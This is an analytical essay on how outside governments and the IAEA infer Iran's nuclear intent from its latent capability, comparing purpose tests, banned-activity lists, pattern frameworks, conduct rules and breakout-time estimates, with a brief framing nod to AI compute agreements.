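# Judging Intent from Latent Capability: Iran's Nuclear Program and Lessons for AI Agreements

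## Background: how a state can be close to a bomb without building one

A country has nuclear latency when it could build nuclear weapons but has not. Any country that enriches uranium for its power reactors acquires some of this capacity. If it enriches enough, it can get close to a bomb without its government having decided to build one. Other governments must then judge its intent from the equipment and conduct they can observe. Iran has posed this problem since 2002, through two decades of inspections, intelligence estimates and negotiations, and two wars since 2025. Governments that agreed to limit the computing power used to train AI would face a similar difficulty, because the same chips and engineers could carry out both permitted and forbidden training.

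### What a bomb requires

A state that wants a usable nuclear weapon needs fissile material, a device that makes the material explode, and some means of delivery.

Fissile material can sustain a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split others. Weapons use either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing plutonium requires a reactor and a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium from spent fuel. Iran has no reprocessing plant, so the argument about its program is almost entirely about uranium.

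Weaponization means turning that material into a working explosive device. In an implosion weapon, a shell of chemical high explosive surrounds a core of uranium metal and compresses it quickly and evenly until a runaway chain reaction begins. Engineers therefore have to convert uranium into metal, cast and machine it, and build a detonation system that fires very precisely. A simpler "gun-type" bomb shoots one piece of uranium into another but needs about twice as much uranium. A warhead must also be small and light enough for its missile. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, Iran's old weapons program aimed at an implosion device for the Shahab-3 ballistic missile.

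Analysts disagree about how much each part matters. Treverton (2013), in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, a case study of the 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iran, calls weapon design a "well-understood engineering chore" and argues that how quickly a state can build a bomb depends on how quickly it accumulates fissile material. That description may understate the difficulty of weapon design. The Congressional Research Service, drawing on reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, notes that Iran does not yet have a viable weapon design or a suitable detonation system, and that it may lack experience with uranium metal. Enrichment still gets most of the attention because a state with a design cannot build a bomb without fissile material.

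### Why one plant serves reactors and bombs

Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself, and only 0.7 percent uranium-235, which can. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes (forms of the same element) behave alike chemically, so plants have to separate them by their tiny difference in mass. Operators turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into centrifuges whose rotors spin at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules move toward the wall, leaving the gas near the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235. Because each machine enriches the gas so little, operators link hundreds or thousands together, each passing its richer gas on to the next.

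Power reactors typically use uranium with less than 5 percent uranium-235, some research reactors use 20 percent, and weapons use about 90 percent. Enriching natural uranium to 5 percent takes more work than enriching it from 5 to 90 percent. If a plant starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 of them uranium-235, and loses none of the 7, it has to remove 860 of the other atoms to reach 5 percent, and only about 132 more to reach 93 percent.

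In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, the physicist John Holdren (2026) calculates the work needed to make bomb material, accounting for the uranium-235 left in the waste. He uses separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Making a kilogram of 93 percent enriched uranium takes about 202 units if the plant starts from natural uranium. If it starts from 5 percent reactor fuel, it needs only 58, because 144 units already went into making the fuel. An operator who has enriched uranium for an ordinary power station has therefore done about 71 percent of the work toward bomb material.

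Scale makes the problem worse, because an enrichment plant much too small to support a power industry can still produce enough material for an arsenal. One large power reactor uses about 20,000 kilograms of enriched uranium a year, while a bomb takes 25 to 50 kilograms of much more highly enriched uranium. On Holdren's figures, the centrifuges needed to fuel one large reactor could instead enrich enough uranium for about 15 gun-type bombs or 30 implosion bombs a year.

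Enrichment is thus the standard example of a dual-use activity, one with both a credible civilian purpose and a weapons purpose. A single-use activity has no credible purpose except the prohibited one. Motives can also be mixed. Russia fuels Iran's one power reactor, at Bushehr, but Holdren lists three reasons Iran might still have wanted centrifuges: a weapons option, insurance in case Russia cut off the fuel, and a start toward fueling future reactors at home. Holdren thinks a combination is most likely, but measuring the centrifuges cannot show how much each reason mattered.

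### Latency, hedging, threshold, breakout

Brewer (2026), in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, treats latency as a spectrum that includes skills as well as equipment. A country near the low end might mine uranium and run a research reactor on low-enriched fuel. A country near the high end has large-scale enrichment, specialists in the relevant explosives, and missiles that could carry a warhead. Brewer stresses that latency is "a measurement of capability, not intent". Many countries have some latency and show no sign of planning a bomb.

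Hedging means deliberately keeping or building latency to have the option of a weapon, without deciding to build one. The researcher Ariel Levite gave the usual definition in 2002, describing a national strategy of maintaining, "or at least appearing to maintain", a viable option to acquire nuclear weapons within several weeks to a few years. Appearance matters because a state may gain influence over its neighbors simply by having them believe it has the option. Bowen and Moran (2015), in *Living with nuclear hedging*, shorten the definition to "nuclear latency with intent", but concede that entirely benign motives can also produce an advanced nuclear industry.

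"Intent" in that phrase means intent to have the option of building a bomb, which is easily confused with intent to build one. Much of the argument over Iran is about whether the evidence shows the latter. A government can have solid reasons for stopping short. As Brewer explains, hedging promises some of the security of a bomb without the risks of a full weapons program, and it suits a leadership that cannot agree on whether to go further. Hedging can also be what remains after a state has cut its program back. The danger is that adversaries will attack while the state is still unarmed, without waiting to find out whether it intends to build a bomb.

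A threshold state has enough latency to build a weapon soon after deciding to. How soon is open to interpretation, and Brewer notes that the threshold has no agreed definition. Iranian officials have described their country in similar terms. In July 2022, Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Iran's supreme leader, said that Iran was technically capable of making a bomb but had not decided whether to.

Breakout is a rapid move from permitted or tolerated capability to what is prohibited. Breakout time, the figure politicians quote, is the time from a state's decision to break out until it has enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It excludes any remaining weaponization work.

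### The treaty, the inspectors and the judges

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), in force since 1970, defines nuclear-weapon states as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, namely the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other party, including Iran, promises not to manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons and not to seek or receive help in making them. In return, Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so long as that use conforms with the promise. The treaty never uses the word "enrichment", but Iran reads Article IV as covering it. The treaty also sets no limit on how close a party may come to a weapon, and its drafters left "manufacture" undefined. A party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

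The same treaty obliges these states to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the IAEA carries out. In its brochure *Serving Nuclear Non-Proliferation*, the IAEA likens the central task to a bank audit. Inspectors compare a plant's books with the state's reports, then check that the material is physically there. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits, and dust samples can reveal traces of undeclared material. An optional agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors more information and wider access, so the IAEA can also offer assurance that a state has no undeclared material. Iran signed the protocol in December 2003 and observed it for about two years, but never ratified it. Iran observed it again from January 2016 to February 2021, according to the disarmament site Hiroshima for Peace.

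Inspectors mainly audit nuclear material. A state that keeps all of its material in the declared locations will pass, whatever its leaders intend. Tests of explosives would be better evidence of a weapons purpose, but engineers can run many of them in buildings that contain no uranium.

Several bodies assess Iran's nuclear program, and they answer different questions. US intelligence agencies try to determine whether Iran has a weapons program and whether its leaders have decided to build a bomb. Their most formal assessment is the National Intelligence Estimate, which all the agencies produce jointly. The agencies attach confidence levels to their judgments. These levels rate the supporting evidence and are separate from estimates of how likely something is.

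The IAEA's secretariat, its professional staff under Director General Rafael Grossi, assesses whether Iran's declarations are correct and complete. Its analysts work mostly from the state's own reports, which they check against inspections, satellite images and other open sources, and a small amount of information from other governments. The secretariat reports to the Board of Governors, a political body made up of 35 member countries. The Board can find a state in noncompliance and, according to the US Department of Energy's booklet on safeguards, report it to the UN Security Council.

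Israel, which is also a party to the conflict, has judged Iran at least partly by its capability. Bowen and Moran point out that before the interim nuclear agreement of November 2013, Iran took care to keep its stock of enriched uranium below a red line that Israel had set. Iran could have crossed that line without deciding whether to build a bomb.

US intelligence and the IAEA answer different questions, so they can reach different conclusions without either being wrong. A government can break its safeguards obligations without building a bomb, and one that meets them can still make a lot of progress toward a bomb. In 2025, US intelligence stated publicly that "Iran is not building a nuclear weapon". On June 12 of that year, the IAEA Board found Iran in noncompliance with its nuclear obligations.

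### The record since 2002

Most of the dates below come from The Journal's *A history of Iran's nuclear program and tensions with the US* (2026), an Associated Press chronology.

- August 2002: Western intelligence services and an Iranian opposition group expose a secret enrichment plant at Natanz.
- October 2003: Iran suspends uranium enrichment under international pressure.
- December 2007: The United States publishes an intelligence estimate that Iran halted its weapons program in fall 2003.
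- July 2015: Iran and the world powers agree on limits to enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions.
- May 2018: President Donald Trump withdraws the United States from the deal.
- April 2021: Iran begins enriching uranium to 60 percent.
- June 2025: Israel, and then the United States, bomb Iranian nuclear sites.
- February 2026: Israel and the United States launch a new war on Iran.
- November 2026: IAEA inspectors still have no access to the sites bombed in June 2025.

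In 2003 Iran halted both enrichment and its weapons work, and the two halts are easy to confuse. It suspended enrichment publicly, and in February 2006 it announced that it would start again. The weapons work was secret, and US intelligence concluded only in 2007 that Iran had halted it. Much of the judges' argument since then has been about whether that halt lasted.

They now have less information. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November that the IAEA's only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (Nakhoul and Irish, 2026) described a stalemate after nearly nine months of war.

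There are roughly four views of what the record means. The first is that Iran only paused its weapons program in 2003 and dispersed the people and know-how so that it could resume later. Brewer cites reports that Tehran tried to preserve elements of the old work, which give this view some support. Brewer's own view is that Iran halted its dedicated program in 2003 and has hedged ever since. Tehran maintains that it never had a weapons program and enriches uranium only for peaceful purposes. Others hold that intent is the wrong test, because enriched uranium determines how quickly Iran could build a bomb and a government can change its mind faster than outsiders can find out.

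## Deciding what counts as a weapons program

In August 2005, the US State Department concluded that Iran was "pursuing an effort to manufacture nuclear weapons". Two years later, US intelligence agencies judged that Iran had halted its weapons program in 2003. The conclusions differed partly because of new intelligence and partly because the agencies defined a weapons program differently. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), the State Department had counted some of Iran's declared nuclear work as part of the weapons program. The intelligence agencies used a footnote to exclude declared enrichment from their definition.

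The NPT does not settle which of them was right. In Article II, Iran promised not to manufacture or acquire nuclear weapons, but the treaty defines neither "manufacture" nor "nuclear weapon". Manufacture could begin with the final assembly of a bomb, the casting of its metal core, a computer simulation, or the plant that enriches the uranium. The treaty also provides no way to decide whether a party has broken it. The UN Security Council has never declared Iran in violation of the NPT.

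Governments and analysts have therefore set their own criteria. Some consider an activity's purpose, some list banned activities, and some judge the pattern of the whole program. Others ignore motive and consider only what a state can do or which rules it has broken.

### Purpose: the Foster criteria

During the treaty negotiations, other governments asked the United States what "manufacture" would cover. William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the Senate the American answer in July 1968. He declined to define the word but said, as a rule of thumb, that facts indicating an activity was intended to acquire a nuclear explosive device "would tend to show non-compliance". Building a prototype would count as manufacture, and so would producing components relevant only to a nuclear explosive.

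Foster also named activities that would not in themselves breach Article II. A state could enrich uranium and stockpile fissile material for a peaceful program, so long as the IAEA safeguarded the work. It could even study the properties of plutonium metal. Safeguards would help allay suspicion, but they would not prove peaceful intent, because a state could still intend to use an inspected plant for weapons.

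This is one government's reading, which it gave to its own legislature. In *What Does Article IV Mean?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2008), the physicist James Acton writes that the negotiators eventually agreed on the purpose criteria, and he cites the arms-control scholar Josef Goldblat as saying that nobody has challenged them. But Acton concedes that a paragraph of Senate testimony hardly settles a point of international law. The Congressional Research Service notes that some experts reject the idea that a state's apparent intentions can put it in breach of Article II.

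The case for judging purpose is that dual-use equipment leaves little else to judge. Ford (2010), in *Dumbing-Down Iranian Compliance Analysis*, argues that without a purpose test any dual-use plant becomes legal once inspectors have access to it. A state could then openly assemble everything it needs for a bomb except the bomb. Ford, a former State Department official, accepts that inspectors are unlikely to find a "Let's build The Bomb!" memorandum. Assessors have to infer purpose, and in 2005 the State Department published five warning signs to help them:

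- undeclared nuclear facilities
- purchases through front companies or with false paperwork
- heavier security than a civilian plant needs
- safeguards violations that look deliberate
- a program that makes little sense for peaceful use and a great deal of sense for weapons, such as making heavy water when all the country's civilian reactors use ordinary water

The weakness is that the judgment depends heavily on the assessor. In the 2010 edition of the same compliance report, the State Department cut its discussion of Article II from 639 words to 162, dropped the warning signs, and made no finding that Iran was violating the article. Ford thinks the Obama administration removed the standards for political reasons, to avoid explaining why it no longer applied them to Iran. A less sinister explanation is that the intelligence agencies had meanwhile concluded that the weapons work had stopped.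 In 2016 the State Department declared the earlier issues resolved. If one department's judgment of one country can change this much, rival governments are unlikely to agree on what the evidence of purpose shows.

The warning signs also fit a state that is only hedging. A government that wants the option of a bomb may hide facilities, buy through front companies and build enrichment plants that its reactors do not need. A government that expects an air raid has reason to bury and guard its plants even if they make only reactor fuel. Foster's wording covers acquiring an explosive device, so it arguably does not cover a state that aims only to be able to acquire one later.

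### A list of banned activities: Section T

A list avoids some of these arguments by naming the acts themselves. The 2015 nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), contains one in Section T of its first annex. The text appears in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015). Iran promised not to work on:

- computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices
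- multi-point explosive detonation systems suitable for a nuclear device
- explosive diagnostic systems, such as specialized cameras, suitable for developing one
- explosively driven neutron sources and specialized materials for them

The ban covered designing as well as making, buying and using. It had an exception for the detonation and diagnostic systems, which Iran could have for non-nuclear purposes if the Joint Commission, a body of the deal's eight participants, approved and the equipment was open to monitoring. Section T had no end date, unlike the deal's main enrichment limits, which ran for a fixed number of years.

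None of the four items requires uranium, so the list covers work that an audit of nuclear material would miss. The list can also save inspectors from arguing about motive. For example, an explosively driven neutron source in an Iranian laboratory would have been a breach regardless of its stated purpose.

Other items still leave room for argument about motive. Blanc (2017) points out in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T* that oil exploration laboratories also use multi-point detonation systems, so an inspector who finds one still has to decide whether it is suitable for a nuclear device. The IAEA's senior technical staff reportedly wanted Iran to declare its past work and equipment of the banned kinds, and also wanted agreed technical specifications for equipment that should cause concern. Blanc opposed the specifications because precise thresholds might in effect license Iran to work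 just below them, and preferred that inspectors take suspicious cases one at a time. That would make the list harder to evade, but it would also require the case-by-case judgment that a list is supposed to replace.

Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright (2024) ran into this problem in *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T*, a later study of Iran's academic literature. They surveyed several hundred recent papers by Iranian scientists and examined 157 closely. They concluded that Iran was probably violating the ban on computer models by spreading weapons-related simulation across its universities. They placed at the center of any such effort SPND, a defense research organization that grew out of the Amad plan, Iran's organized weapons effort of the early 2000s. A defense ministry spokesman had said that SPND had contracts with 100 universities.

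The contracts show that SPND had access to the researchers, but not what any given simulation was for. The papers describe civilian research or conventional military research, and Gorwitz and colleagues acknowledge that such cover stories are often hard to see through. To call a paper a breach, a reader has to decide that the researchers were really simulating a nuclear device, which is again a judgment about purpose. The finding also came after the United States had left the deal in 2018 and Iran had stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments altogether in February 2021.

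### Work that involves no nuclear material

Inspectors also need the authority to check for the activities on a list. Iran's safeguards agreement mainly covers nuclear material, and lawyers disagree about whether it lets the IAEA investigate explosives tests or computer models that don't involve such material.

The disagreement starts with the wording of Article III of the treaty, under which a state accepts safeguards to verify "the fulfillment of its obligations assumed under this Treaty", with a view to preventing the diversion of nuclear energy to weapons. A broad reading counts the promise not to manufacture a weapon among those obligations, so inspectors may investigate weapon design. A narrow reading limits inspectors to checking that nobody has diverted nuclear material, so a laboratory that has no such material is outside their remit.

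*New IAEA DG report on Iran Still Incorrect on the Legal Mandate* (2013), a post on the legal blog Arms Control Law, supports a narrow reading of the IAEA's mandate. The IAEA maintained that Iran's safeguards agreement "authorizes and requires" it to verify both that Iran has not diverted declared material and that it has no undeclared nuclear activities. The post rejects this claim and objects that the IAEA cited decisions of its own Board of Governors as authority for what the agreement means. If the post is right, the agency has even less basis for asking about explosives.

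The IAEA can use special inspections to reach places a state has not declared, but the rules for these also focus on nuclear material. A 1991 agency document quoted by the Congressional Research Service suggests using one when the agency has plausible information that a state is keeping nuclear material outside safeguards or has a nuclear facility that it should have reported. A test of ordinary high explosives might not meet either condition.

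A practical argument on the other side is that inspectors cannot confirm that a laboratory used no uranium if they are not allowed to look at it. New Paradigms Forum's *Iran, Nonproliferation, and the IAEA* recounts that some of Iran's early nuclear work was thought to be outside the IAEA's jurisdiction because it supposedly involved no nuclear material. Iran turned out to have been violating its safeguards obligations for years.

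Iran has also objected that answering questions about weapons work would expose secrets about its conventional forces and missiles. In 2008 the IAEA offered to discuss ways to protect those secrets and later made specific proposals, but Iran did not provide the information.

Other governments addressed the legal gap by giving the inspectors more authority. Between 2006 and 2010 the Security Council required Iran to cooperate fully with the IAEA's investigation. The 2015 deal let inspectors request access to undeclared sites to check for any "activities inconsistent with the JCPOA", whether or not they involved uranium. If Iran and the IAEA could not agree within 14 days, the Joint Commission had 7 days to advise on a solution, by a vote of five of its eight members if necessary. Iran then had 3 days to carry it out.

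Some doubt remained about how to verify Section T. In September 2017 Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, said of the section that "our tools are limited" and asked the deal's participants for more clarity. Russia, which has long worried about the agency's mandate expanding into disarmament, had a different view of how to verify it. Blanc thought the gap was small. The agency reportedly believed that the Additional Protocol alone covered 90 to 95 percent of the verification needed, and the deal's access rules were available for the rest.

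Iran now accepts none of these extra powers. It stopped observing the Additional Protocol in 2021. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of the old Security Council requirements, which took effect again that September. But Iran told the IAEA in June 2026 that it has no obligations under them.

### Pattern: the nuclear firewall

Single activities are often ambiguous, but the program as a whole may be easier to interpret. The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, consulted dozens of experts over six years on how to assess a program as a whole. *Toward a Nuclear Firewall* (Dalton, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017) presents the resulting framework. Its co-authors include Ariel Levite, whose earlier definition of hedging is the one usually used.

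Analysts ask whether each activity in a nuclear program has a plausible explanation of its own, given the quantities, materials and costs. They also compare the whole program with a template of what nearly all peaceful nuclear power programs do, to judge whether it looks genuine. Governments routinely make the first kind of assessment in private, and Dalton and colleagues present the template comparison as their innovation.

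The template lets analysts treat what is missing as evidence. For instance, a country that launches satellites needs ground stations to receive their signals. If it builds rockets but no stations, its space program may be cover for ballistic missiles.

The IAEA already checks a state's declarations for completeness and correctness. The firewall adds checks for compatibility, cohesion and consistency. The examples below come from Iran's record and from Carnegie's indicators.

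- Completeness: has the state left anything out? In June 2003 the IAEA reported that Iran had failed to declare natural uranium that it had imported.
- Correctness: are the declared facts true? Figures that Iran supplied in 2024, and later withdrew, indicated that it had understated the uranium at one laboratory in its declaration of 2003–2004.
- Compatibility: does an activity fit its stated purpose? Dalton and colleagues hold that genuine enrichment research never needs more than about 100 grams of low-enriched uranium. If a "research" plant accumulates many kilograms, the explanation does not fit.
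- Cohesion: do separate activities fit together as a weapons program? The framework covers eight areas of weapons research, many of which have other uses. A country working in all eight deserves far more scrutiny than a country working in one or two.
- Consistency: does the program have the ordinary features of a civilian one? A state that makes reactor fuel without an independent safety regulator or accident liability arrangements lacks things that real power programs have.

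Cohesion is the odd one out, since a high score is the bad result.

Analysts color each activity and the overall program green for peaceful, yellow for dual-use or red for weapons. Enrichment is yellow because it is dual-use. A program can be red when its activities together are strong evidence of a weapons effort, even if no single activity is conclusive. At a seminar held by VCDNP, a nonproliferation center in Vienna, the framework's developers described around 50 technical indicators, along with political, economic and other contextual ones.

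The indicators separately measure a country's latent capability, meaning how much of the work needed for a weapon it has already done, and how well its activities match their stated purposes. A country with a large, credible nuclear industry could therefore score high on capability without looking suspicious. A mismatch is the more useful warning while a country is still years from a bomb, but both measures matter once it is close.

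Dalton and colleagues think that training troops to store nuclear weapons, or including the weapons in war plans, may show that a government intends more than hedging. In several cases, states began such preparations years before they had a usable weapon, so this evidence could appear early enough to be useful.

This approach's main advantage is that it can work with incomplete information. A state can hide one laboratory fairly easily, but it would have to fake much of a civilian industry to pass every test. It is hard to decide how much weight to give each sign. Carnegie built only a trial version of an algorithm to combine them, and Dalton and colleagues say it needs rigorous statistical work before governments could rely on it. They also withheld some indicators, which makes the system harder to cheat but also harder for outsiders to check.

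The checklist is also less neutral between countries than its designers intended. A country raises more concern if it has a hostile neighbor, is internationally isolated, or has fewer than ten power reactors that need the fuel. Brazil, which enriches uranium and has two working power reactors, would meet the last condition. A threatened state can do little about its neighbors. Dalton and colleagues deliberately accept more false alarms because they want an alarm to start a conversation, not to be the sole basis for punishment. That choice makes sense in diplomacy, but it would make the checklist a poor basis for an air strike.

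### Conduct and capability, whatever the motive

Acton (2009) argues in *The Problem with Nuclear Mind Reading* that enforcement should not consider a state's purpose at all. Inspectors can establish that a state failed to report a shipment or a plant. Their mandate does not include finding out why, and Acton thinks they could not find out even if it did. Acton argues that when the IAEA treats intentions as important anyway, its members get into unresolvable disputes about ambiguous activities. They become less likely to act decisively, and the rules lose credibility. In a 2008 talk described in the blog post *overemphasizing intent* (2008), Acton also said that focusing on motive sends the wrong message to future violators.

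The Board mixed the two questions in its September 2005 resolution. It found that Iran's many breaches amounted to noncompliance, which is a finding about conduct. It then cited an "absence of confidence" that Iran's program was exclusively peaceful as one reason the matter fell within the Security Council's competence. It did not report Iran to the Council until February 2006.

Acton found a precedent for ignoring motive in the 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal report, a US plan for international control of atomic energy. The report proposed that an international authority run all dangerous nuclear activities. In *Acheson-Lilienthal Already Said It* (2009), Acton quotes its claim that detection would be easier because "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". An inspector who found a national uranium mine or separation plant would not have to determine its purpose.

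The precedent supports Acton only in part, because the 1946 plan would have banned the operations themselves. Under the NPT as Foster described it, a state may mine and enrich uranium so long as it accepts safeguards. Apart from work on an actual weapon, the violations left for inspectors to catch are mostly failures to declare or cooperate. A government could follow every reporting rule and still get very close to a bomb. Acton's approach would miss this case, which Ford's purpose test is meant to catch. It can also be too broad, because it treats a concealed experiment the same way whether or not it had anything to do with weapons.

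Later in 2009 Acton proposed that NPT members recognize safeguards noncompliance as a violation of the treaty, according to a summary reposted by Kearney (2009). Acton argued in *Deterring Safeguards Violations* (2009) that responding to noncompliance would place no extra burden on states that follow the rules.

A rule about conduct probably would not have produced quick enforcement by itself. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in noncompliance because Iran had not cooperated fully with the investigation of undeclared nuclear material. Although this finding was about conduct, the Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council to give it a last chance to cooperate. Israel attacked the next day. Governments that agree on a breach may still hesitate because they disagree about what enforcement would achieve.

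The other way to leave out motive is to draw a line at capability. Ford (2025) suggests that Iran was close to becoming a "virtual" or "latent" nuclear weapons state, and perhaps already was one, because it could quickly build a weapon from its enriched uranium. Outsiders can measure a stockpile, at least while inspectors have access, and they do not have to wait for proof that a state has decided to build a weapon, which may come too late.

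But the NPT contains no such line, so governments have to negotiate or impose one. In the 2015 deal, Iran agreed that for 15 years it would keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to no more than 3.67 percent. Crossing that limit, like crossing Israel's earlier red line, would not show that Iran had decided to build a bomb. An imposed limit has the added problem that the other state never agreed to it.

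Each approach can miss a real weapons program or wrongly identify one, but the approaches differ in which error is more likely.

| Approach | What observers need to establish | Error it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose (Foster, Ford) | Why the state is doing the work, inferred from secrecy, purchases and economic sense | Mistaking a hedge for a bomb program, or excusing a bomb program with a good cover story |
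| Banned list (Section T) | Specific acts, often in laboratories that hold no uranium | Missing work that falls just outside the list or passes as civilian research |
| Pattern (Dalton and colleagues) | Many activities over several years, and which features of a civilian program are missing | Raising false alarms, especially about isolated or threatened states |
| Rule-breaking (Acton) | Whether the state has declared everything accurately and cooperated | Missing a state that follows the rules and gets close to a bomb, or overreacting to a breach unrelated to weapons |
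| Capability (negotiated or imposed limits) | Amounts of material and equipment | Treating a civilian program or a hedge as a decision to build |

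## Measuring how close the state is

Governments that judge Iran by its capability usually measure it by how long Iran would need to get a bomb once it decided to build one. Around the time of the June 2025 strikes, American officials and agencies gave answers ranging from less than a week to three years. Most of these answers were compatible because they were estimates of different things.

### Material, device, warhead

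Breakout time is the shortest of the estimates because it covers only the time needed to produce the uranium. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put it at "probably less than one week" in its *2025 Worldwide Threat Assessment*, prepared for Congress that May. In June, General Michael Kurilla, who commanded US forces in the Middle East, told Congress that Iran could make enough uranium for one simple weapon in a week and enough for ten in three weeks.

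A crude device, which has to explode but does not have to fit on a missile, takes longer. On June 21, the day President Trump ordered the strikes, a US intelligence agency estimated that Iran could build one in three to eight months if it had no technical or logistical delays, according to CBS News' *One U.S. report assessed Iran was 3 to 8 months from nuclear*. Unnamed sources in Ynetnews' *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* gave a similar prewar estimate of three to six months, including enrichment.

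A warhead that a missile can carry takes longest. Lillis and Cohen (2025), in *Israel says Iran was racing toward a bomb*, reported a US assessment that Iran was up to three years from being able to produce and deliver a weapon to a target of its choosing. This is the least certain of the three figures because it is an upper limit, it came from four unnamed people, and other estimates were shorter. The Iran Primer's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Advances* gave several months to more than a year for a warhead on a missile, and the experts in a fact check by Sherman (2025) gave estimates from months to two years.

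Public debate conflated these estimates. Trump said Iran was "weeks away" from a bomb, and the White House press secretary said it could make one "within weeks". The US broadcaster VOA had earlier reported official warnings that Iran could produce "a nuclear warhead in as little as one to two weeks". One to two weeks was a reasonable estimate for the uranium, but far too short for a warhead according to any of the intelligence estimates above. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, was more careful, saying "weeks to months", but only if Iran decided "to finalize the assembly", which seems to assume it had already made the parts.

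The confusion continued after the strikes. In early 2026 the US envoy Steve Witkoff said Iran was a "week away" from bomb-making material, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it was not enriching uranium at all. In Axios' *What to know about Iran's uranium stockpiles* (2026), the nonproliferation expert Miles Pomper distinguished two issues: "one is the material and one is the capability".

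### What breakout time measures

Iran's breakout time fell much more than the time it needed to build a bomb. The earlier figures below come from the Congressional Research Service, and the 2025 figures are the US estimates for material and a crude device.

| Period | Material for one bomb | First device, including its material |
|---|---|---|
| Under the 2015 deal | At least a year | About a year |
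| Spring 2022 | As little as a week | About a year |
| May–June 2025 | Probably less than a week | Three to eight months |

The 2015 deal limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium to keep its breakout time, the time needed to produce the material for a bomb, at a year or more for at least ten years. US intelligence thought building the device would also take about a year. Iran could do both at once, so it was about a year from a bomb. By 2022 its breakout time had fallen to a week, but it would still have needed roughly a year for the device, so it was hardly any closer to a bomb.

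The change still mattered, because enrichment at declared plants is the part inspectors can see. A year of enrichment would have given other governments months to respond, but once Iran needed only a week, it could in principle finish the less visible work on the device first and leave enrichment until last.

It is less clear why the device estimate then fell from about a year to a few months. General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, had already given an estimate of "several months" in testimony in March 2023, without explaining the assumptions behind it. His testimony came before the weapons-related research that officials reported in 2024 and 2025, so that research cannot be the whole explanation.

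Breakout time also depends on where Iran would enrich uranium, and the one-year figure assumed it would use its declared plants. The US government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones, although neither the US nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence of secret enrichment. A State Department official called breakout a "useful metric" for setting negotiating goals, which is a more modest use than predicting when Iran would have a bomb.

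A fall in estimated breakout time can also be hard to reverse, because engineers keep what they have learned even if their country ships its uranium abroad. State Department officials thought that if Iran had returned to the deal's limits, its breakout time would have risen but stayed below a year, because its engineers had learned to run better centrifuges.

### Material for nine bombs

Another common measure is the number of bombs that Iran's uranium could supply. The IAEA's May 2025 quarterly report to its Board, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, estimated that on May 17 Iran had 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. The IAEA's unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material at which the agency can no longer rule out a bomb. *Entering Dangerous, Uncharted Waters* (Albright and Burkhard, 2022) puts this at 41.7 kilograms for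 60 percent uranium.

Dividing 408.6 by 42 gives 9.7, so Iran had material for nine bombs, with some left over, if it enriched the uranium further.

The same calculation gives six bombs for the 274.8 kilograms Iran had on February 8. The stock grew by 133.8 kilograms over the next 98 days, or about one bomb's worth a month. Iran had previously made 6 to 9 kilograms a month, according to a Reuters report cited in Online.UA's *Enough for 6 nuclear bombs*. Production rose after December 2024, when Iran began feeding two groups of centrifuges at its Fordow plant with uranium enriched to 20 percent instead of 5 percent.

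"Nine bombs" is shorthand for nine significant quantities of nuclear material, and Iran would still have had to build the devices. A significant quantity is a round figure used to plan inspections, and a particular bomb might need more or less.

The sum also leaves out uranium at lower enrichment. In May 2025 Iran had another 274.5 kilograms enriched to as much as 20 percent and about 5,500 kilograms enriched to as much as 5 percent. Whether this uranium is included helps explain why counts differ. In November 2024 US intelligence wrote that Iran's stockpile would be enough for "more than a dozen" weapons if Iran enriched it further. At about that time Iran had 182 kilograms of 60 percent uranium, according to Grossi in Iran International's *Iran is only non-nuclear armed state enriching uranium to 60%, IAEA says* (2025). That was enough for four weapons by the IAEA's yardstick.

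Inspectors could measure the 60 percent uranium made at Iran's declared plants much more precisely than they could count its centrifuges. The September edition of *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of this uranium on June 13, the day Israel attacked, and inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it. But Iran had stopped letting them monitor centrifuge production in 2021, and the IAEA wrote that it could never fully reconstruct what had happened since. It therefore could not be sure how many centrifuges Iran might have had outside those plants. Since the strikes, it has not been able to verify the uranium either.

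### What 60 percent shows about intent

Just Security's *Why War?* recounts that on June 18, 2025, the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany and the EU's foreign policy chief told their Iranian counterpart that Iran's program "largely exceeds any credible civilian purpose". In Dalton and colleagues' terms, the program failed the compatibility test.

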